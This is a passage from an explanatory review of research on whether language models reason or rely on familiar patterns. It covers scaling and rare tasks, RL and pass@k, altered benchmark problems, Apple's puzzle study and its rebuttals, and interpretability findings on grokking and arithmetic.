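The strength of these adjustments depends on how much error is left on the common tasks. A wide network soon learns nearly everything useful about those tasks, so they change its weights very little, and it retains what it learned from one rare example until the next arrives. A narrow network always has more to learn about the common tasks. In the example, a network with room for four features might briefly learn B's first feature, but A's fourth has a higher utility and would replace it. A network with room for five would keep B's first feature, because A's fifth has a lower utility.

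Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding examples of a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplying them all at once, which left the task's overall frequency unchanged. Narrow networks learned the task each time the examples appeared and forgot it before the next time, while wide networks kept some of what they had learned and built on it.

They then trained ordinary language models from the open OLMo family in five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion weights, on up to 210 billion tokens of natural text. They inserted tasks that were very unlikely to occur in this text already. For these tasks, they gave each of 100 random tokens a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, a line such as "address analyze pony" meant that the first token had a lower value than the second, with "pony" standing for "true". In the addition task, the third token was the one whose value equalled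 the sum of the first two, minus 100 if the sum was 100 or more. Each task had 10,000 possible lines, and the researchers kept half of them for testing. The frequency ranged from about a thousand lines in every batch to one line in every ten batches. At the lowest frequency, a full run of about 50,000 batches would contain only about 5,000 lines.

The larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than the smaller ones. They also did well on the lines kept for testing, so they had learned the hidden order of the tokens instead of only memorizing lines. Models learned less from the same total number of lines when the researchers delivered 100 lines every 100 batches instead of one line per batch.

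The researchers also measured the interference directly, by comparing the direction in which ordinary text pushed the weights with the direction that would improve the comparison task. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the average was 0.10 in the model with 20 million weights, though it varied widely between batches. In the model with a billion weights, the average was below 0.0001, so ordinary text barely disturbed the weights that the rare task used.

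This is good evidence that model size alone can make rare patterns learnable, at least for two artificial tasks and models that are very small by current standards. Huang and colleagues do not present it as a complete account of scaling. They also note that making a task more frequent in training may be more efficient than making the model larger.

### From the familiar answer to the right one

Brazil is about 15 times larger than France, but a large open collection of training text mentions France 211 million times and Brazil 67 million times. A model asked which country is larger will be wrong if it picks the name mentioned more often, although this method often works because large countries tend to get more mentions. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used such questions at successive stages of training to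 check which of three things best predicted a model's choice: how often the text had mentioned each name, which name came first in the question, or the true answer.

Small models with 163 million weights began by choosing the more familiar name. They then switched to choosing by position, such as always picking the last name mentioned. Some went on to answer correctly. The result depended on how many practice comparisons the researchers had mixed into the text:

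| Share of practice comparisons | What the small models did after the first phase |
|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | Chose by position until training ended |
| 0.1% | Chose by position, then began to answer correctly after about 2,500 steps |
| 1% | Began to answer correctly within 1,000 steps, with no positional phase |

When the researchers evened out how often the text mentioned each country, the first phase weakened and the models learned the task sooner. Because the researchers changed the data themselves, this shows that the frequencies helped cause the shortcut. However, selecting different passages may also have changed the topics, and the researchers could not fully rule out that this affected the results.

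The same order appeared in four OLMo-2 models trained only on natural text. When comparing countries by size, the models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights kept choosing by position throughout training. The 13-billion-weight model began to compare correctly after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-weight model after about 400 billion tokens. Early in training, the largest model favoured the more familiar name in eight of nine tasks that asked for the smaller or lower item, although the more familiar name is usually the wrong answer in those tasks.

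A critic who tested the model with 7 billion weights would have found what the competence claim predicts, but results from a larger transformer in the same family would have refuted the claim on that task. Late in training, the small models still did better when the right answer was also the more familiar one, and even the largest OLMo-2 model struggled with some of the comparisons.

### Procedures in the training text

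If a model can answer a question only when its training text contained something relevant, it matters whether that was the answer itself or a method for finding it. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this in two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They took 5 million documents from the training text and estimated how much each had contributed to the models' answers. Measuring this exactly would mean removing each document, retraining the model and comparing the results, which would take far too much computation. They instead used influence functions, which approximate the result by calculating how the probability of an answer would change if a document counted slightly more or less during training.

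For each model, the researchers used 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. They looked for the answer to each question in the 500 most influential documents for that question. With the smaller model, they found the answers to 55% of the factual questions but only 7% of the mathematical ones. With the larger model, they found 30% and none. Answers to many of the arithmetic steps appeared elsewhere in the sample but had little influence.

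Text that showed how to do the calculation did influence the mathematical answers. For all 20 slope questions, the 100 most influential documents for the larger model included some that gave the method as a formula or code. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others that used different numbers.

So the models were doing something more general than Blockhead, the imaginary machine that looks up stored replies. However, the study covered only 5 million documents, a small part of the training text, and may have missed the most influential ones. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, but they call their results evidence, not proof. They also found no sign of a method carrying over from one kind of problem to another. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) offers some evidence that methods can carry over. Training models on abstract, rule-based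 data before ordinary text improved what they later learned from language, code and mathematics.

These results favour a weaker version of the competence claim, in which models do best when their training has demonstrated the right procedure, even if the particular problem is new. This criticism is much less damaging because it also applies to people, most of whom can find a slope only because someone showed them how.

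### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that the reinforcement learning of the time did not free models from depending on how often patterns occur in human text. They compared models before and after this training on problems whose answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning might in principle reduce that dependence, because it rewards models' own successful attempts.

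Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@1 of 1%, but a pass@256 of 92%. Comparing the two can therefore distinguish a model that has become more reliable from one that can solve more kinds of problem. Suppose a model has a 1% chance on each of two problems before reinforcement learning. Training raises its chance on the first to 90% and lowers its chance on the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

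Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26% to 42% during training while pass@256 fell.

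Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved on one test, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the problems. The base models were also already fairly likely to write the solutions that the trained models gave. Making the trained models' output more varied did not close the gap. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions did solve problems that its base model could not.

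This argument depends on what "ability" means. If a base model gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, so even pass@256 would be close to zero. If reinforcement learning raised its reliability to 95% per step, it would succeed 36% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but for any practical purpose the trained model has a new ability. Yue and colleagues used relatively short problems, on which a few hundred attempts are enough to show what a base model can do. They accept that pass@k would be meaningless for an astronomically large k, because random typing would eventually succeed.

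Their results also come from open models with at most 32 billion weights and fairly short training. One of the programming models was trained on 12,000 problems for 832 steps. The researchers left open whether a model could exceed the abilities of its base model with far more training, or with training in which it acts and sees the consequences.

Later work disputes the broader conclusion. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do if it follows a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones. This is plausible because a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, since no attempt earns a reward. Success on easier problems can raise its chance of solving a harder one from practically zero to a level where some attempts earn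 a reward and the model can learn from them.

The o1 results also support this. Rare tasks improved most after reinforcement learning, although the comparison changed both the model and its use of written reasoning. Yue and colleagues' finding is therefore best read as a limit of the methods and scale used in early 2025.

### Model size, data and architecture

The evidence is fairly encouraging for scaling. Larger models of the same design learn patterns that smaller ones miss, so a failure on a rare task is weak evidence about what a larger transformer would do. Scaling could still be very expensive, because the world contains an enormous number of rare tasks and they all compete for the model's limited capacity. Developers can also add practice examples, rebalance the data or give the model a search tool, none of which requires an architectural leap.

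It is harder to blame the architecture based on these studies, because none of them trained a different design on the same data. Huang and colleagues derived the utility rule for a much simpler network without attention, and the reasoning applies to any system with limited capacity that learns by reducing its average error. A new architecture with the same training goal could well favor common patterns too. To support the architecture claim, a different design would have to learn rare tasks from far fewer examples than a transformer of similar size and training compute. Humans often learn from a handful of examples, which suggests that this is possible, but they differ from language models in much more than architecture.

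zelphirkalt's worry about events that are absent from the data survives all of this. If a task never occurs in training, π is zero, and so is the utility of every feature that only this task needs. A model of any size would leave those features out. It could succeed only if the new task needed nothing beyond features and procedures that it had learned for other purposes, and if it managed to combine them correctly when the task arrived. Counting the training data cannot reveal how often that happens. It takes problems that differ from the training data in known ways.

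## Tests that alter familiar problems

A model that correctly adds 35 and 46 may have worked out the sum or may have seen it before. Researchers can often tell which by changing the problem while keeping the reasoning that it requires. A model that reasons should do about as well on the new version. A model that recalls should do worse, because its training data probably never contained that version. The changes come in several kinds:

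| Change | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mia picks 35 apples on Monday and 46 on Tuesday. How many does she have? | 81 |
| Names | Tomasz picks 35 plums on Monday and 46 on Tuesday. How many does he have? | 81 |
| Numbers | Mia picks 38 apples on Monday and 57 on Tuesday. How many does she have? | 95 |
| Irrelevant clause | Mia picks 35 apples on Monday and 46 on Tuesday, five of them rather small. How many does she have? | 81 |
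| Convention | The original problem, with all numbers in base nine | 82 |
| Size | Mia picks apples every day for a year. How many does she have? | The sum of 365 numbers |

In base nine, "10" means nine. Five plus six is eleven, or one nine and two, so the solver writes 2 and carries 1.

Some of these changes test reasoning more fairly than others. Changing the names should make no difference, but working in base nine requires the solver to override a well-practised habit, and adding 365 numbers gives even a careful solver many chances to make a mistake.

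### Results from 2023 and 2024

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and other models on eleven tasks, each in its usual form and in a form that changed a familiar convention. One task was addition in base ten and in other bases such as nine, and another used chess openings on the normal board and on one with the knights and bishops swapped. The researchers also checked whether the models understood the new convention, since a model that misreads the instructions has not necessarily failed at reasoning. The models generally beat chance on the unusual forms but did consistently worse than on the usual ones, often by a wide margin. Pure lookup would have failed on the unusual forms, so the models had learned something more general, but they still relied heavily on familiar conventions.

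*Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, tested language models on multiplication problems of different sizes. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. The researchers also trained GPT-3 further on a very large number of small multiplications. It became nearly perfect at the sizes it was trained on but still failed almost completely at larger ones. The researchers concluded that the models matched fragments of calculations from their training without learning the procedure.

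*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates and generated many versions of each with different names and numbers. Accuracy usually fell when the numbers changed, though only slightly in the strongest models. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy much more. The worst-affected model lost about 65 percentage points, and an early version of o1 fell from about 95% to 77%. One problem asks how many kiwis someone picked over three days and mentions that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. School problems rarely include a number that the solver should ignore, so subtracting the five may partly reflect a reasonable guess about what the question meant.

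Scores on the original problems can also reflect both recall and calculation. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested models derived from DeepSeek-R1 on 250 GSM8K problems in 11 languages, asking for an answer before the models had written any reasoning. In English and several other widely used languages, about 20% of the answers were already right. The researchers found signs of both partial memorization and calculation inside the network.

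### Noise in long calculations

All these figures are for models that developers have long since replaced. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on two of Dziri's tasks. These are reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. One task was to multiply 7869 by longer and longer numbers. The other was to choose entries from a list to get the largest possible total without choosing any two neighbours. For this second task, the prompt explained the method. Accuracy still fell as the inputs grew, although Gemini 2.5 Pro did markedly better than the other two.

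Raju and Netrapalli attribute the fall to noise. Each step of a long calculation depends on only a few tokens, such as two digits and a carry. If the model's attention scores are slightly off, irrelevant tokens also contribute a little. These contributions accumulate as the input gets longer, and the model writes a wrong token once the total error passes a threshold. In the resulting formula, accuracy depends on the length c, a noise rate r and a number q, which roughly counts the wrong tokens that compete with the right one. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to

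accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. Accuracy appears to collapse suddenly, even though the method and the noise rate stay the same throughout.

The full formula fitted most of the results from eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. The simpler formula behind LeCun's argument, which assumes that errors at each token are independent, fitted poorly. The full formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The researchers suspected that the model was switching between methods, and the formula fitted when they prescribed a single method. The evidence for noise is indirect because it comes from accuracy scores, not measurements inside the models.

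They also reduced the errors by telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite each number as a polynomial, which labels every digit with its place. For example, 7869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9. With this prompt, Flash multiplied more accurately than Pro did with an ordinary one. Better labels probably wouldn't help a model so much if it lacked the procedure for multiplication.

### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known test of this kind is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), also from Apple. The researchers wanted problems whose difficulty they could set exactly and whose every move a program could check, so they chose four puzzles:

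| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a line with one empty space, by sliding or jumping forward | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for n = 3, with a boat for two |
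| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Depends on the arrangement |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model it was built from. It also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

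On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, accuracy fell to nearly zero for both. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. These models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew harder, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even with plenty of tokens left.

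Shojaee and colleagues then put correct algorithms for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompts. The models only had to carry them out, which should be much easier than discovering them. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes.

The models were also inconsistent between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed the three-pair River Crossing, which takes 11. The researchers suggested that large River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web. That explanation fits the competence claim, but they had no access to the training data and could not check how often each puzzle appeared in it.

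They concluded that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, noted that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957, and called the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI "truly remote".

### Impossible crossings and long answers

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three. The Apple researchers had included such cases and counted every answer to them as a failure.

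The second objection was that, at about ten tokens per move, a list of moves for 13 disks would take some 80,000 tokens, more than the Claude and DeepSeek models could write. Some outputs had also ended early with a note that the full list would be too long. In a small number of trials, Lawsen asked four models for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, and they mostly succeeded.

The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. They note that the models mostly failed at three pairs anyway. The objection about length is weaker, because Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks, well within the limit. On the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40.

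Writing a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi does not settle the matter either, because such programs are common in textbooks and online, and a model could recall one. A person who writes such a program shows that they know the method, but a critic can fairly ask for the same evidence from a model on a less famous puzzle.

Another common reply is that small errors add up. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that researchers have mistaken failures to execute a plan for failures to reason or plan. This is probably true of many failures, but a constant error rate per move would not produce Apple's results. If the first error typically came at around move 40, the error rate would be about 2.5% per move, and a model would complete the 31 moves for five disks less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always completed them, so the risk of error must have increased with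 the size of the puzzle. Either noise that accumulates with length or a method that works only for small puzzles could explain this.

### Reruns with newer models

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, so that the length of the answer could no longer be the obstacle. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks onwards and often moving disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule.

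River Crossing gave the opposite result. With a boat that held four people, the model reliably ferried 100 pairs across in up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. A boat for four can take two complete pairs over and bring one back, and repeating this moves any number of pairs safely. No such routine works with a boat for three, so the solver has to search. The model could therefore carry out a very long solution if it followed a simple repeating pattern.

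Raju and Netrapalli made the Tower of Hanoi solution harder to recall by shuffling the disk labels. They also supplied a rule that determines each move directly. Accuracy fell with the number of moves as it had before, and their noise formula fitted the decline.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, located the errors more precisely. They supplied the strategy and requested each move separately, giving only the current position. On Tower of Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move. Voting among several answers at each move can remove such errors. In 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had used a similar system to solve the 20-disk puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake.

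Voting did not work as well for Checker Jumping. The models rarely made mistakes on most moves, but on a few positions they were wrong more than half the time, so adding votes did not correct the mistake. With voting, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting solved the puzzle in 96% of runs with 16 checkers of each colour, but never with 15. The difficult positions differed between models. Pushkin and Abbé then asked the models for the next eight moves whenever the votes disagreed, which often exposed a bad first move. This raised GPT-5.2's success rate with 17 checkers of each colour from zero to 80%.

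Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They used nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty and counted an answer as correct only if a program accepted all of it. At the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded. No model solved the fifth level of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs. On SAT-type logic puzzles, GPT-5 Pro had a perfect score up to the sixth level, while most of the other models failed from the third level onward.

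Even a small constant error rate produces a steep fall in success on the Tower of Hanoi, because the number of moves roughly doubles with every disk. Under the formula used by Utsho and colleagues, which is the same as LeCun's, a solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time solves the puzzle 88% of the time with seven disks, 60% with nine, 36% with ten and only 2% with twelve. This undermines their assumption that genuine reasoning would decline gradually, which is their basis for taking an abrupt collapse as a sign of pattern matching.

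### Potemkin understanding

Researchers can also keep a concept the same and change the task. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time but did much worse when they had to recognize examples, produce their own or edit one to fit. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that it did not rhyme.

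Exams for people contain only a few questions because people misunderstand a subject in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who can define a rhyme scheme can normally spot one. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a model may misunderstand in ways that no person would. If so, a good exam result does not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. This is a strong objection to inferring human-level ability from exam scores.

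This result is weaker evidence that models have no grasp of the concepts. Among concepts that a model had defined correctly, the reported failure rates were 55% for recognizing examples and 40% for each of the other tasks. The 55% is on a scale where pure guessing counts as 100%, so the models were wrong on a little over a quarter of the examples. Rhyme is also an awkward case, because a language model receives tokens rather than sounds. People, too, can often state a rule of grammar or statistics that they fail to follow.

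### The argument from surprising failures

*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, draws a conclusion about architecture from everyday failures. In one example, six pieces lie on a three-by-three board, and the solver has to reach a target arrangement in as few moves as possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 all made illegal moves. GPT-4.5 also claimed that its 30-move answer was the shortest, though 15 moves are enough. But when first asked how to solve such puzzles in general, Claude named a suitable algorithm and then wrote a program that found the 15-move solution.

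Other examples came from fiction. Claude gave a toddler the inner life of an older child and had federal agents with full legal authority disguise themselves as health inspectors. The author thought that models apply the nearest stereotype without looking at the actual problem. More training would easily fix each case, but the author doubted that "this kind of an architecture" could handle real novelty if all the existing training had not prepared the models for tasks this simple.

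The author added that later success on these tasks would not be evidence against the view, because developers could train on them once the post was public. This is reasonable for the published examples, but not for successes in general. If failure on a fresh, simple task makes the view more likely, success on one must make it less likely. Selection is also a problem, because someone who looks for strange failures and reports only those will find some in almost any system, including people.

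A better test would be to choose a set of simple tasks in advance, keep it private and try it on each new generation of models. A steady rise in scores would count against the view. One person quoted in the post had done roughly this with ten logic puzzles. DeepSeek solved two and o3-mini solved three.

The author named some things that would count, including a return to the earlier rate at which larger models improved at generalizing. The author was initially 70% confident that reasoning models would not change this conclusion. In the comments, another participant argued that longer reasoning could catch such errors. The author realized that a model could learn to check its draft for anything strange or contradictory, and cut that confidence to at most 30%. The author also explained that at least a few more breakthroughs would probably come before AGI, but did not claim that transformers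 could never reach it.

Other commenters reported that o1, o3 and o4-mini could solve the sliding puzzle, at least two of them by writing a search program. The post had also predicted that models would continue to produce few novel results and would generalize poorly outside fields where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics and programming. The open mathematical problems that AI models solved in 2026 are evidence against the first of these predictions and weaker evidence against the second.

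Language models still failed in surprising ways in early 2026. *BrainBench* (2026) consists of trick questions designed to elicit a standard but wrong answer. On questions with an unstated physical constraint, the average score was 40%, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 73%. The newer models scored well above GPT-4o Mini, an older and smaller model, in most categories. But on questions about negations and exceptions, GPT-4o Mini scored highest, at 73%, and GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning scored lowest, at 47%.

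### How people do on altered problems

People's reasoning also depends on familiar content. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, the solver sees four cards and has to say which ones to turn over to check an if-then rule. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox found that none of their students solved a version about letters and numbers, while nearly three-quarters solved a logically identical version about checking the ages of beer drinkers.

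People often fail to transfer a method, too. In the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak told people about a general who divides an army among several roads and reunites it at a fortress. They then asked how to destroy a tumour with rays that would harm healthy tissue at full strength. The answer is to aim several weak rays at it from different directions. About 30% thought of this unprompted, compared with about 75% after a hint to use the story. A commenter on the LessWrong post made a similar point about school knowledge, and another replied that this only shows how badly schools teach.

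Other comparisons favour people. In 2024 Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave people and GPT models problems such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?" and then repeated them with a shuffled alphabet. People still did well, but the models did much worse. Shojaee and colleagues note that people did better on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition. Models did worse on the newer one, possibly because the older questions had leaked into their training data.

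Few of the studies of altered problems gave the same versions to people under the same conditions, so they rarely show how far below human performance the models were. One commenter on the LessWrong post tried the sliding puzzle as a language model would, writing only text and crossing nothing out, and repeatedly lost track of the pieces before finding the 15-move solution. Communications of the ACM concedes that many people fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but argues that people invented computers to do such things reliably. That is a sensible demand to make of a machine, but it is a higher standard than human-level intelligence.

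### From lower accuracy to the architecture

If a model's accuracy falls when a problem's names are changed or an irrelevant clause is added, that is good evidence that the model relies too much on familiar patterns. It is much weaker evidence about why the model does so, because these tests, like the studies of training data, compared transformers only with one another or with people.

Some of the comparisons count against an architectural explanation. The versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning share an underlying network, as do DeepSeek-R1 and V3, yet the reasoning version in each pair solved larger puzzles. The difficult positions in Checker Jumping also varied between models. If the transformer's basic design caused those errors, they should occur in more similar places across models. Voting and lookahead also improved the results without changing the models.

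The noise hypothesis gives the architecture claim some support, since imprecise attention would be a weakness of the architecture. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that a design that filters out irrelevant tokens might reduce the noise. That could be a fairly small change. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over Flash indicates that noise can also fall without a new kind of network. The architecture claim would gain much more support if the same failure persisted despite larger models and better training, then disappeared in a different design trained on the same data.

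Accuracy also reveals little about the method behind an answer. A model that applies one general rule unreliably and a model that combines hundreds of narrow rules could get the same score on every test described here. To tell them apart, researchers have to look inside the network.

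## Inspection of what small and large models have learned

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can read all its weights and every number it computes, but these numbers are unlabeled. Researchers mainly use two tools to work out what they mean. A probe is a small program that learns to read a fact, such as the position of a piece on a board, from the numbers the network computes. If the probe succeeds, those numbers contain the information, although the network may not use it. An intervention changes or deletes some of the numbers to see how the output changes, which gives better evidence of whether the network uses the information. Both tools work best on small networks trained for a single task, because the researcher controls everything in the training data.

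### A rule with one entry missing

Gray used small networks of this kind to test whether transformers can do more than interpolate. They had to predict a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all change together according to a fixed rule. In the main test, a cell's next value depends on its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour. The value is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and 0 otherwise. This rule is known as XOR, and it has eight entries:

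| Pattern | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In each run, Gray hid one entry. Suppose it is 110. The training software ignores the network's output wherever that pattern occurs, so the network never receives the correct value, 0. Similarity points to the wrong answer. The patterns that differ from 110 by one digit are 010, 100 and 111, and they all give 1. The three that differ by two digits give 0, and 001, which differs in every digit, gives 1. If closer patterns count at least as much as more distant ones, with weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃, then the votes for the right answer minus the votes for the wrong one come to

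3w₂ − 3w₁ − w₃

This can never be above zero. Gray proved that several standard methods of interpolation fail in the same way.

The missing entry still leaves a trace. The network had to predict four steps in a row, and its prediction for each step became the input for the next. The fourth cell in this row has the pattern 110:

| Step | Correct values | If the network gives 1 for 110 |
|---|---|---|
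| Start, seven cells | 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 |
| First step, middle five cells | 1 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 **1** 1 0 |
| Second step, middle three cells | 1 1 1 | **0 0** 1 |

The training software ignores the wrong value in the first step, but it counts the two errors in the second step because the patterns that should have produced those cells are not hidden. The network can remove these errors by giving 0 for 110. Gray checked with an equation solver that two steps are always enough to determine the hidden values, and that one step never is.

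Gray counted a run as a success if the network got at least 70% of the hidden cells right:

| Rule and training | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| XOR, 50 passes through the data, each of the eight entries hidden in turn | 8 of 80 |
| XOR, 220 passes, only the six entries that had failed every time | 47 of 60 |
| Rule D, with the predicted probabilities fed into the next step | 10 of 10 |
| Rule D, with predictions rounded to 0 or 1 first | 1 of 10 |
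| Rule D, predicting a single step | 0 of 10 |

Rule D is more complicated. It depends on five cells, and Gray hid eight of its 32 entries. Networks that predicted only one step got 63% of the hidden cells right, about the same as always guessing the most common value. If Gray numbered the XOR patterns in the usual binary order, the networks recovered 110 in none of the ten short runs and all ten long ones.

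Gray then examined two networks that had got every hidden cell right. A probe read the XOR value barely better than chance after the first layer but correctly 98% of the time after the second, so the networks had computed the value themselves.

This refutes the claim that transformers can only interpolate. It also weakens the earlier worry that training doesn't push a network to learn what never appears in its data. The answer for 110 was never in the training data, but the network needed it to predict other cells. The worry would still apply to an event that left no trace in the data.

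The result depends on an unusual training method, so Gray's second experiment used the ordinary next-token training of pretraining, in which the model receives the true earlier tokens and a wrong prediction does not affect the next one. The experiment trained networks to work out which two operations connected some whole numbers, using 48 of the 49 possible pairs of operations. On the missing pair, the networks averaged 42% accuracy, compared with 4% for the best interpolation method, though no proof rules out interpolation in this experiment. Gray concludes only that the architecture can recover unseen rules. The experiments do not show that any particular large model does so, or that scaling will bring unlimited improvement.

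### An exact algorithm and a collection of shortcuts

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-understood case of a learned rule, in a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, so the answer is 13. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

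The network had learned to add by rotation. Imagine a dial with 113 marks. Turning it by 55 marks and then by 71 takes it once around and leaves it at 13. The network represents each number a by the sine and cosine of an angle w × a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It then combines the angles of the two inputs with a standard identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

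For each possible answer c, the network computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder. With only one value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as high. For example, with k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one mark short of a full turn. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer wrong by 8 would score about 1.4.

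When Nanda and colleagues deleted these five frequencies from the network's computation, its accuracy fell to chance. When they deleted all the others instead, it performed slightly better than the intact network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change during training as one from rote memorization to "principled understanding". That description seems fair for this one task, and the result shows that a transformer can go from memorized answers to a general method without any change to its architecture.

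General language models seem to do arithmetic less neatly. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four of them, including two sizes of Llama 3 and GPT-J, the model that multiplied common numbers more accurately than rare ones. It used short problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 1,000 in the smaller Llama model, and traced the answers to individual neurons, the units that make up part of each layer. One neuron activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of every answer in that range. Others respond to features such as whether the first number is even. Each neuron has only a small effect, but many of them raise the probability of the correct answer, 158.

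The smaller Llama model could do most of its arithmetic with about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, and 91% of those neurons fitted a pattern that the researchers could name. Deleting all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems the pattern applied to, and by less on other problems. When the model got a problem wrong, it still had relevant neurons, but they gave the correct answer too little support.

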